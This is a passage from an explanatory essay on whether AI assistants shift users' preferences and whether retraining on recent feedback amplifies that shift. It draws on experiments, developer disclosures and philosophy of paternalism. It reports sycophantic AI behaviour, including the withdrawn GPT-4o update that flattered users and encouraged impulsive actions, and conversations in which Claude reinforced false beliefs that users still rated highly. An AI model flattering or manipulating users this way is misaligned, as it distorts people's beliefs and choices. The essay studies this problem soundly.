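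In a separate trial, people had a single conversation and answered the same question about companionship before it and a month later. At one month, the difference between the warm and cold versions was only 1.3 points and not statistically significant. The researchers did not ask in between, so an effect could have appeared and faded, or never appeared. Repeated conversations seem to matter more than a single one, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

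The month-long experiments did not measure what happens after people stop using an assistant. Shi and colleagues took their final measurement on day 28, Kirk and colleagues at the end of four weeks, and Ibrahim and colleagues after three weeks. These experiments show that shifts can build up or hold steady during regular use, which may be the more relevant case for people who use an assistant every day.

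How long a shift must last to affect preference data also depends on how developers collect judgments. If an app asks users to compare two answers during a conversation, even a shift that fades within ten minutes can affect the data. Paid annotators may not have used an assistant for hours or days before they start work, although they then spend the day reading its answers. In the earlier model, if a shift fades between rounds, retraining amplifies it only slightly unless the influence is strong.

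### How much people change anyway

People also change their answers when no assistant is involved. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants completed several sessions over up to two weeks, choosing which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The researchers mixed six repeated comparisons with new ones, reordering the patients and their details to make the repeats harder to recognize. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same comparison changed about 6–20% of the time on average. The rate was lowest for easy comparisons and higher when each patient had several advantages.

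This inconsistency is not directly comparable to an AI-induced shift, because changes in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose 80% of raters usually prefer the careful answer about the car, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual judgment 10% of the time. About 74% of recorded judgments will favour the careful answer, both this month and next. Inconsistency moves the figure closer to an even split but doesn't make it drift over time.

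The control groups in the AI experiments are a better comparison for drift in the average. In the study by Teng and colleagues, ratings fell by 0.20 points over two weeks after neutral conversations. In the OpenAI study, willingness to choose AI fell by 1.2 percentage points over 28 days in the non-personal group. Both changes are much smaller than the largest shifts in the same studies, so ordinary drift probably doesn't explain those larger shifts. But the control groups also used chatbots, so they don't show how people would have changed without AI.

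Inconsistency is a bigger problem for a developer trying to detect a shift in one person. If someone reverses two of ten earlier judgments, that could easily be ordinary variation on hard questions. Random reversals can also contribute to overshoot, as noisy labels did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment.

Some changes in the kidney study were more systematic. Many participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on, and models trained on a person's answers from different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). The participants may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them, and the researchers point out that it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone. Rating answers for weeks could likewise change how paid annotators judge, whatever the assistant does.

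### From preferences to ratings of answers

These experiments do not yet show that using an assistant changes which AI answers people favour. Someone can become more willing to confide in a chatbot and still like the same kinds of replies. The persuasive chatbot in Teng and colleagues' study changed participants' moral judgments, but participants found it no more likable or convincing than the neutral one. Rahman and colleagues found that people's opinions of the models did not predict how far their values had shifted.

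The longest record of ratings comes from Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, in which participants rated their assistant after every conversation. They initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Engagement ratings had fallen by 0.17 points a session for the warm versions and risen by 0.19 for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings were similar for both, and neither gained a clear advantage over the month.

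The loop depends on people's preferences shifting toward the assistant they use. This happened with the cold versions, but users of the warm ones seem to have grown tired of the warmth. If developers trained on these ratings, the declining appeal of warmth could reduce the drift. Yet users of the warm versions, though they found them less engaging over time, also became more interested in AI companionship than users of the cold versions did. Training on whether users came back might therefore reinforce warmth, while training on how much they enjoyed each conversation might not.

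The ratings also don't measure which style people would choose, because each participant used only one version. A person could rate a warm assistant lower each week and still choose its answers over a cold assistant's every time.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with an AI model for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. Participants rated the model as more competent and useful each day, but their ratings of how appropriate its responses were stayed flat. Some of the increase could come from people learning how to get better advice. Personalizing the model made little difference to any of these ratings. The study had no other style of assistant for comparison, so the ratings don't show that people's tastes changed in any particular direction.

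In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral versions, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one, even though the chatbots remembered nothing between conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt less understood over time, and the decline was faster with warmer versions. These findings may both be right, because agreeing with someone is different from being warm and the two teams used different models. They suggest that ratings can rise or fall with use.

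Ibrahim and colleagues also had a separate sample of 500 people hold a short conversation with each of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, without telling them which was which. When asked which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but not that it gave more useful advice. The result supports the idea that human judgments can push an assistant toward flattery. It doesn't show that flattery changes those judgments, because the researchers didn't offer the same choice to people who had just spent three weeks with one of the styles.

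### When judgments change but preferences don't

Preference data can also change when people want the same things but judge by a different standard. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to produce such changes. They taught participants a simple driving game in which each move cost one point, a coin earned one and reaching the destination earned 50. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. In some pairs, one route had earned more points so far, while the other showed better decisions about where to go next.

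The rules of the game stayed the same, so participants always had the same information about what was valuable. The researchers still used three methods to change which routes participants preferred.

- *Displaying a number.* Some participants saw how many points each route had earned, and others saw how far it fell short of the best possible play. Each group's choices moved toward the measure on display, although nobody had told them to use it.
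- *Training.* Participants who had practised judging by one of these measures followed it more closely than untrained participants did.
- *Changing the question.* Different wording also moved choices, but less consistently.

In a follow-up, participants were trained in one game and then judged routes in another. Training in the simpler measure, points earned, carried over to the new game, but training in the more demanding measure didn't, perhaps because it had tired people out.

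A developer who changes the interface or the instructions between two batches could therefore mistake the effect of that change for a shift in preferences. An assistant might also train its users in a similar way, by repeatedly showing them one idea of what a good answer looks like. The experiment makes this more plausible but doesn't test it, since the training was explicit and the task was a game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point to earlier work in which people adjusted their judgments because they believed a system would learn from those judgments.

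Working conditions might also change what raters prefer. A rater who has spent hours reading distressing material might start to favour different answers, and if many raters work under the same conditions, averaging their judgments wouldn't remove the effect. Researchers have proposed an audit to look for signs of this effect in publicly available models, but they have not shown that it exists, and testing some of their predictions requires data that only developers have.

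### The range of persistence, and the missing measurement

Measured shifts lasted from less than one task, for values after a neutral conversation, to at least two weeks, for moral judgments after deliberate persuasion. Several weeks of regular use can maintain or increase a shift, but the studies that lasted that long did not follow people after they stopped. In the earlier model, retraining on recent data could add almost nothing or a great deal to a shift, depending on where in this range its persistence falls.

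None of these experiments measured which way using an assistant shifts people's choices between AI answers, or tested whether people acquire a lasting taste for AI-styled text. Researchers could test both by assigning people to different styles of assistant, or to none, for several weeks. Everyone would judge the same pairs of unlabelled answers before the trial, at the end and a month later. If each person judged only one pair, detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two groups would take about 1,600 people in each, but having each person judge many pairs would reduce that number. If the loop operates, each group's choices should move toward the style it used, although Kirk and colleagues' ratings suggest that, for warmth at least, they might move away from it.

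## Evidence from deployed assistants

The suspected feedback loop is most likely to occur in assistants that millions of people use and developers keep retraining. To detect it, outside researchers would need to know how much weight developers give old judgments and how users' preferences change after each release. Developers have published a little about how they retrain, but almost nothing about how their users' preferences change.

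### What developers disclose about old data

Meta has published the most detailed accounts. Over six rounds of retraining Llama 3, it kept old judgments for the reward model but mostly left them out of DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta favoured recent batches for DPO because the answers in them resembled the current model's, a reason unrelated to raters' tastes.

Old judgments could still influence Llama 3 through the reward model. Before DPO, Meta typically had a recent version of the assistant write 10–30 answers to each prompt, used the reward model to choose the best one, and trained the next version to imitate that answer. Older judgments would have diluted any AI-induced shift at this stage, but DPO would have passed it on almost in full. The overall amplification would depend on how much each stage affects the final model.

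Meta discarded old training data while developing Llama 2, but the data were answers written by the model, not human judgments. Up to the third version, Meta trained each new version on the previous version's best answers, as scored by a reward model. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. *Llama 2* reports that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but gives no figures. The model had probably forgotten the skill because examples of it had dropped out of the training data, and the decline did not reflect a change in human preferences.

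Meta kept old human judgments in the training data for Llama 2's reward models, including the public comparisons it had started with. It kept these because they did no apparent harm and might stop the assistant from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. They included more than 350,000 comparisons from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had published between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Meta therefore had something close to pre-deployment data in its mixture, although it had not kept the data to counter shifts in preferences. The data would be an imperfect anchor to earlier preferences, since about half of these comparisons are between summaries rather than a chat assistant's answers.

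The models behind Meta's chat characters also combine old and new data. For each new version, Nie and colleagues started from the same Llama 3.1 model and rebuilt a set of example answers from the most recent user traffic. They added some of Llama 3.1's original training data, including preference data, to maintain its scores on standard benchmarks. Most of the reward came from trained annotators' judgments. Users' behaviour had a smaller role: the team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used the predictions to help choose example answers.

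Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long tests. The assistant may have been getting better at giving users what they had always wanted, or users' tastes may have been moving toward the assistant, with each new version adapting to the change. Meta assigned users to the old or new version at random, so both groups had similar histories with earlier versions. The tests could therefore measure which version people preferred that week, but not whether earlier versions had changed their preferences.

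Other developers disclose less. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is also unknown, which matters because an AI judge with fixed parameters doesn't get used to brisk answers, so relying on one would weaken the feedback loop. When an app asks users to choose between two answers, the choice may be used for training or only for evaluation, depending on the developer.

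No major developer appears to have published how much weight it gives judgments of different ages. Outsiders can't tell which retention policies the leading assistants of 2026 use, so they can't compare the effects of different policies.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

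OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

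With some invented numbers, we can see how a new signal can override an old one without changing it. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If user ratings have a weight of $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer's lead is

$$(1-w)-2w = 1-3w$$

Training favours the candid answer as long as user ratings have less than a third of the weight. Above that, it favours the flattering one, even though the primary signal favours candour as strongly as before.

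Adding a new signal could weaken an anchor in the same way. Suppose a developer reserves 20% of the preference data for early judgments, then adds a separate signal from recent ratings and gives it half the total weight. The early judgments would then have 10% of the influence. In the earlier model with lasting shifts and a constant overshoot, this reduction would double the eventual shift, even though the developer hasn't deleted or reweighted any of the preference data.

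User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' positive response. A retention policy wouldn't have affected this decision, since it covers only the training data. A developer could train on a well-chosen mixture of old and new judgments and still release whichever candidate model current users like most.

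OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The episode shows that user feedback can override an existing check on an assistant's behaviour, but not that users' preferences had changed. People who already liked agreement would have given the same ratings, and the update had been fully released for only about three days before the rollback began, which left little time to change anyone's tastes.

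OpenAI's update is also an imperfect example of new data displacing old. OpenAI did not disclose how old the data behind either signal were, so the important difference may have been who gave the feedback and how, not when. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and OpenAI thinks several of the changes may have contributed. OpenAI also did not disclose whether it later trained on the ratings users gave the withdrawn version. If it did train on them, some of that version's influence could have outlasted the rollback.

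### One hundred simulated people

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* includes a theorem describing how people and an AI system can mistake echoes of their own beliefs for new evidence. It also reports simulations of a population that consults an AI system. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI language model, played 100 people whose initial opinions came from a Reddit debate forum. In one run, the question was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals because she did not retire after a second cancer diagnosis.

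Another copy of the model played an authority on the topic. In each round, it read all 100 opinions and wrote a summary view. The simulated people, who believed the authority was an expert, read its view and revised their own. A larger model then placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with the two most extreme positions at the ends.

Opinions on the Ginsburg question began in two camps, with an overall average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost everyone was close to 0.9. The population also converged near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9, on the other three topics. Some simulated people switched sides completely.

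The Ginsburg group moved well past its original average, as the suspected loop requires. An authority that only averaged opinions and repeated the average should have brought people together near the middle, so something else must have moved them. The authority may have exaggerated the more popular view, which the researchers note language models tend to do. Or GPT-4.1-Nano may lean one way on the question. The same model simulated the authority and all 100 people, so a slight leaning could have entered at every step. Replacing the authority with one that couldn't see the group's opinions would help distinguish the two explanations.

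The simulation also involved no retraining. The authority read only everyone's current opinions each round, which most closely resembles training on only the latest judgments. Letting it read the original opinions as well would have roughly tested whether older data anchors preferences.

### Diversity in ChatGPT conversations

The researchers then looked for signs of a feedback loop in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models on a separate website over about a year. They reasoned that if people and models reinforce each other's ideas, the ideas in users' messages should become less varied, and that this decline should speed up when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

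To measure variety, they used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups further up. Their main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. It also left out 97,809 conversations with near-identical openings, which probably came from automated use. They call their main measure *lineage diversity*:

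$$D = 1-\frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|\,/\,|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

Here $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree, $u$ and $v$ are two concepts drawn at random from a set of messages, $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest group that contains both, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. If every pair is unrelated, the smallest group is always the whole tree and $D$ is 1. If every message is about the same concept, $D$ is 0. If the tree has a million concepts and every pair falls within a group of 1,000, $D$ is 0.5.

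This measure is very sensitive to repetition. Suppose 99% of pairs in a tree of a million concepts are unrelated and 1% are identical. The identical pairs dominate the average, and $D$ falls to about 0.33. A few people who keep returning to one subject could therefore lower $D$ substantially.

The researchers next tested whether the trend in diversity bent on the dates when the website switched to a new model version. They fitted one curve to the data before each switch and another to the data after it, then compared the slopes where the curves met. This method, called a regression kink design, relies on the fact that most outside influences, such as a growing user base, change gradually and shouldn't cause a sudden bend on those dates.

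On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches with enough data to test. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, the researchers estimated how each additional update affected the same person's diversity, controlling for the date, the user's language and other factors. The table compares these estimates with the bend at the last GPT-3.5 switch, where the results were least consistent. The p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this strong if the updates had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

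| Measure of diversity | Bend at the last GPT-3.5 switch | Effect of updates on active users |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage, moral, political and religious concepts (main measure) | Down, p < 0.05 | Down, p = 0.07 |
| Lineage, all conversations | Down, p < 0.05 | Down, p = 0.50 |
| Lineage, without suspected automated use | Down, p = 0.15 | Down, p = 0.35 |
| Depth in the tree | Down, p = 0.41 | Down, p = 0.98 |
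| Spread across topics | Up, p = 0.06 | Down, p = 0.035 |
| Lack of overlap between conversations | Down, p = 0.63 | Down, p = 0.030 |

All six estimates for active users point downward, but the main measure's estimate is not significant. Only two are, and both come from measures that the researchers treat as secondary because those measures ignore how topics relate to each other. All six estimates use the same conversations, so their agreement on direction is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent studies would be.

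The long-run trends are also mixed. Over the year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Diversity also tended to fall with use among heavy users and rise among light users. The researchers suspect this is partly because people who find the model less useful stop using it. They call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain what caused the drops.

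Even a clear result from this analysis wouldn't establish that discarding old preference data amplifies shifts in human preferences. A change in trend when a new version replaces an old one suggests that something about the new version mattered. That version may have learned from users' earlier conversations, as the hypothesis requires, or it may have handled political questions differently, so that people raised them less often. The researchers assume that new versions trained on newer human data, but they don't analyze OpenAI's retention policy, which isn't known to have varied within the data they studied.

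The variety of topics people discuss is also a poor measure of their preferences. Everyone could come to want more praise while discussing the same range of subjects, or people could discuss fewer subjects while still wanting the same kinds of answers.

### Ratings in real conversations

User ratings are closer to preference data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared ratings of Claude with signs of *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation could undermine users' beliefs, values or choices. They divide this risk into three types.

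- *Reality distortion* could leave a user with false beliefs, for example if Claude confirms a delusion.
- *Value judgment distortion* could replace the user's moral judgment with Claude's, for example if the user asks whether they are a good person and relies on the answer.
- *Action distortion* could lead the user to hand over personal decisions, for example by sending messages to a partner that Claude wrote word for word.

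Claude Opus 4.5 classified conversations of each type as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Over 95% of its classifications were within one level of a human's. That standard is fairly lenient, since confusing mild with moderate still counts as agreement, and the main comparisons depend on that boundary.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, more than severe potential of any other type. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

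The researchers also used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held across subjects.

Ratings were also above average when conversations showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often including expressions of regret. Users seem to give lower ratings when they notice the harm, but someone who has come to believe a false story has no reason to object to it. A developer who trains on these ratings would discourage the assistant from leading users to violate their values but reward it for instilling false beliefs.

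These ratings don't show whether users would have preferred an answer without the worrying feature, because a thumbs-up covers the whole conversation and users weren't offered such an answer. When an answer tells users what to do, they may also approve of it because it is clear or well written. Still, if users found this kind of influence unpleasant, their ratings should have been lower.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more candidates barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The reward model therefore favoured them less than the raw ratings would suggest, but did little to discourage them. Adding raw ratings as a second signal might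 upset this balance, much as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. The suspected loop would produce roughly this pattern. The rise began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the researchers don't think the releases alone explain it.

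A change in who gives feedback, and why, could produce the same trend. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 600 complaints about broken code and 40 conversations (4%) with disempowerment potential. If better models eliminate 500 of the complaints, the same 40 conversations make up 8% of the remaining 500. The observed rate also rose within the subjects where disempowerment potential was most common, so a shift between subjects can't explain the whole increase. But users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable users may have started giving feedback. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations and think several probably contributed.

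### Changed preferences, changed users or changed tasks

The same difficulty applies to almost any records from a deployed assistant. In the car example, support for the careful answer fell from 80% to 40%. The records would show this drop if people had changed their minds, which is the most obvious explanation, but they would also show it in two other cases.

In one scenario, the early and later raters are different people. Patient raters choose the careful answer 90% of the time, hurried raters choose it 30% of the time, and neither type's preferences change. If patient raters make up five sixths of the early group and one sixth of the later one, careful answers win 80% of comparisons in the early group and 40% in the later one.

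In the other case, the people and their tastes stay the same but their requests change. Everyone chooses careful answers 90% of the time for major decisions and 30% for quick questions. If major decisions fall from five sixths of requests to one sixth, the overall share of careful answers again falls from 80% to 40%.

OpenAI said in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. If people's requests have changed but their tastes haven't, old judgments about major decisions are still accurate, and a reward model that takes the request as input can learn both patterns. Discarding the old judgments then loses information without helping the assistant keep up with changing tastes.

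A change in who rates the answers has different consequences. If patient people still use the assistant but no longer rate its answers, training on only the latest judgments makes the assistant worse for them. If they have stopped using it, the assistant may have driven them away by giving brisk verdicts. The next round of judgments would then come from the hurried people who remain, making the next assistant even brisker. Sharma and colleagues likewise suggest that new models may change who uses Claude and which users give feedback.

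This loop can run without changing anyone's preferences, so it produces no AI-induced shift and doesn't count as amplification. It could still look exactly like a ratchet in the assistant's behaviour and the preference data. Discarding old data would make the loop worse, because the early batches may be the only record of what the people who left wanted. Tracking the same people on the same kinds of requests would rule out changes in users and tasks as explanations, but a developer would still need a comparison group to tell whether the assistant caused any remaining change.

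## Whether training on earlier preferences is paternalistic

Suppose a developer has ruled out changes in users and tasks as the cause, and knows its assistant has made people prefer brisk answers. If the developer keeps old judgments in the training data, the next assistant will be less brisk than its users now want. Those users could fairly object that they like brisk answers, that nobody asked them, and that other people's tastes from years ago are no reason to give them something else.

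The objection assumes that current preferences have more authority than earlier ones, but it is hard to defend a general rule that favors either.

### Bob before and after his conversion

Carroll and colleagues study AI systems that can change the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. Standard reinforcement learning uses a single reward function, which assigns a number to each action. Their model instead has a separate reward function for each *cognitive state* a person could be in. A cognitive state includes the person's beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences, and the system's actions can change it.

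In the conspiracy example, Bob has two cognitive states. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or does nothing, which returns him to his original state.

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

Original Bob would not want the content even if he became a believer. Converted Bob would want it even if he stopped being one.

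If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, three steps of conspiracy content total 100 and three steps of nothing total 30, so the system converts him. A defender of this scoring could say that original Bob's objection should count for more when he faces years of conspiracy theories. But converted Bob could then value the theories more highly, and each version of Bob could keep raising his number to exceed the other's indefinitely.

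If the system scores every step by Bob's original preferences, showing him conspiracy content for three steps totals −300 and doing nothing totals 30, so the system leaves him alone. This example supports using original preferences as an anchor, but the result depends on when the scoring starts. If Bob is already a believer at that point, the same rule keeps him a believer. If he happened to lose his belief, the system would convert him back, against his wishes at the time. A developer whose "earliest" data came from people already used to chatbots would have the same problem.

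New data may not free him either. Carroll and colleagues note that if the developer retrains the reward model periodically, converted Bob may simply say again that he wants to stay as he is. They also consider a system that replans at every step using Bob's current preferences. It wouldn't convert original Bob, but it would keep converted Bob as he is. Latest-only training similarly gives a system no incentive to convert anyone, but if overshoot has already converted people, each new batch of judgments confirms the change.

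Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to scoring by a person's final preferences, since raters judge an answer after reading it. Under that rule, converting Bob scores higher than not converting him, 100 to 10, in a single step. The comparison is loose because it holds only if one answer is persuasive enough to change the rater's standards.

### Derek, Diana and eight ways of scoring

Bob's case makes original preferences look like the safer choice, but Derek's makes them look like the riskier one. Carroll and colleagues adapt Derek's case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike it and rate each step at −10.

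A system that scores by Derek's original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it. Training on someone's earlier preferences can therefore cause a shift away from those preferences. A system that scores by his preferences at each moment leaves him alone, which seems better. Making a new plan at each step didn't help Bob, but it does help Derek, because the system stops pushing him once he is unhappy.

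Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, but she doesn't want it to. Once she is energized, she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue even when she is tired. Her payoffs are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy content. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on payoffs must treat them the same way. Even nudging Diana isn't obviously right, since she may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

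Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules. The table shows what each rule recommends in interactions of more than two steps when Bob starts unconverted, Derek starts out not writing and Diana starts tired.

| Preferences used to score the system | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Convert | Leave alone | Nudge |
| Those held at the end | Convert | Push | Nudge |
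| Those held at the start | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone |
| Those held at each moment, with influence forbidden | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Those held now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone |
| One set the developer picks as correct | Depends | Depends | Depends |
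| All of them, acting only if none prefers inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

They conclude that every rule either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. Leaving everyone alone is a poor rule for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. The rule in the last row allows some help. Another of their characters, Taylor, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all rate staying undecided as the worst outcome, so the rule lets the system encourage either career. Most real disagreements between earlier and later preferences will be harder to resolve.

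The analysis means that a developer can't defend an anchor, or the lack of one, just by saying that it satisfies people's preferences. Some compromises may still be acceptable, and Carroll and colleagues note that people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### The charge against anchors

Someone who asks an assistant for advice in 2030 might get an answer shaped partly by what raters preferred in 2021. Those raters didn't know what would happen in the years between, and their recorded preferences would keep the same share of the training weight even if everyone alive changed their mind. Suppose chatbots had existed in 1960 and developers had reserved 20% of the weight for that year's judgments. A mother asking today whether to go back to work would get an answer based partly on what raters thought of working mothers in 1960.

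Training on a person's own earlier preferences can do similar harm. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Tomašev and colleagues use simulations to quantify the harm to society. In these, a personal assistant pulls each person back toward a running average of their past values, while experience pulls them toward the values that best suit current social conditions, which keep changing. At the default settings, people lag 40 time steps behind social change, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. If the assistant learns a tenth as fast, so that the average reaches further back, the lag rises to 220 steps.

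The drawback is larger if institutions follow public opinion. Suppose social conditions also move 5% of the way toward people's average values at each step. By the paper's formula, if assistants have no influence, society then changes at half the pace that outside forces alone would set. That fraction falls to a third at the default settings, and to a twelfth if the assistants learn a tenth as fast. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because people and institutions hold each other back.

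A fixed anchor would be worse than a running average in one respect, because it never moves. A running average eventually moves at the same speed as the person, so the lag stops growing. If we replace the running average in the simplest version of their model with a mix of 80% current values and 20% original ones, people follow social change at about 71% of its speed, and the gap keeps widening.

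The model includes the harm of training on older preferences but not the benefit. Its assistants never overshoot, so there is no AI-induced drift for old data to prevent. It also treats the values that suit current conditions as the best ones to hold, so any delay in adopting them counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making ethical claims, and that resisting some social changes may be a moral necessity. If society were drifting toward cruelty, for example, the same 20 extra steps of delay would be welcome.

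The last part of the charge is about who decides. A developer that reserves weight for "early" judgments has to choose which year counts as early, and it could choose a year when raters happened to share its views. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has standing to define what is good for people: individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions, or some combination. An AI company that sets a retention policy decides part of this question itself, usually without anyone outside the company knowing.

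A shared anchor also pulls everyone toward the same preferences. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues give every assistant the same developer-defined values, which makes distinct subcultures more alike even when people have little influence on each other. An anchor made of pooled judgments would be more like those values than like a record of each user's own past.

### What makes an act paternalistic

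In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that an act is paternalistic if it meets three conditions.

- *Interference:* it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy.
- *No consent:* the person has not consented.
- *Motive:* the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

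An anchor usually meets the condition that the person affected has not consented. Users rarely know what a retention policy is, and on Dworkin's reading, people have not consented to something if they don't know it is happening to them.

It is less clear whether an anchor interferes with anyone's liberty. Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's ability to handle money, so he leaves that child's inheritance to another child to manage. The first child had no legal claim to the money, and it is hard to say what liberty the father has restricted. Users likewise have no claim to an assistant trained only on last month's judgments. They can still ask an anchored assistant to be brief, or use another one. A developer would interfere much more plainly if it trained the assistant to ignore requests for brief answers, or lied about why the answers were long.

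Under the motive condition, two developers could train on identical data and only one of them would be acting paternalistically. Meta kept early comparisons in the data for Llama 2's reward models for technical reasons, which isn't paternalism, whatever effect the old data had on users. If Meta had kept them to protect users from their own changing tastes, the charge of paternalism would be much stronger.

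A developer might also limit the influence of recent ratings to protect people other than the users who gave them, because each user's ratings help train the assistant that everyone gets. If a million users come to like flattery and rate it highly, new users get a flattering assistant they never asked for. Gerald Dworkin distinguishes between stopping the sale of cigarettes, which protects smokers who have accepted the risk, and stopping pollution, which protects people who have not. Limiting the influence of recent ratings for the sake of new users looks more like stopping pollution.

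Some philosophers define paternalism more broadly. *Internal and External Paternalism* counts interference with someone's decision-making as paternalistic even when it is merely indifferent to that person's values or desires. An anchor to earlier preferences fits this definition more easily, although the developer must still be acting for the person's own good.

None of these definitions requires a paternalist to decide what is good for someone using that person's own past judgments. A government that requires motorcycle helmets relies on other people's views about safety. A developer that uses strangers' old judgments to decide what is good for today's users could therefore be paternalistic in the ordinary sense. Users would also have a separate complaint that these strangers have no right to shape their assistant. That complaint is about representation, and it would apply even if the developer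 had kept the data by accident.

### Three replies

Defenders of anchors can point out that training only on recent judgments also favours someone, because it gives all the weight to whoever rated answers last month. Those raters may be paid annotators with little in common with the users. Supporters of "nudging", or arranging choices so that people are more likely to choose well, similarly argue that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so somebody's decision will influence what people eat. *Constructive Alignment* also argues that once preferences can change, developers need some further view of which changes are improvements.

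This shows that leaving out old data isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that every choice is equally defensible. Current raters can at least respond to the assistant people use now, and next month's raters can correct their mistakes, while the raters of 2021 can't do either. That seems a good reason to use current preferences by default and to require an argument for giving weight to older ones.

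The second reply provides such an argument. People may want protection from influence they didn't choose, and the drift in the suspected loop fits that description, since nobody asked the assistant to make them fonder of praise. Soft paternalism, as Gerald Dworkin describes it, permits interference only to make sure that a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In John Stuart Mill's example, we may stop someone from walking onto a damaged bridge if we have no way to warn them. If they know about the damage and still want to cross, we have to let them.

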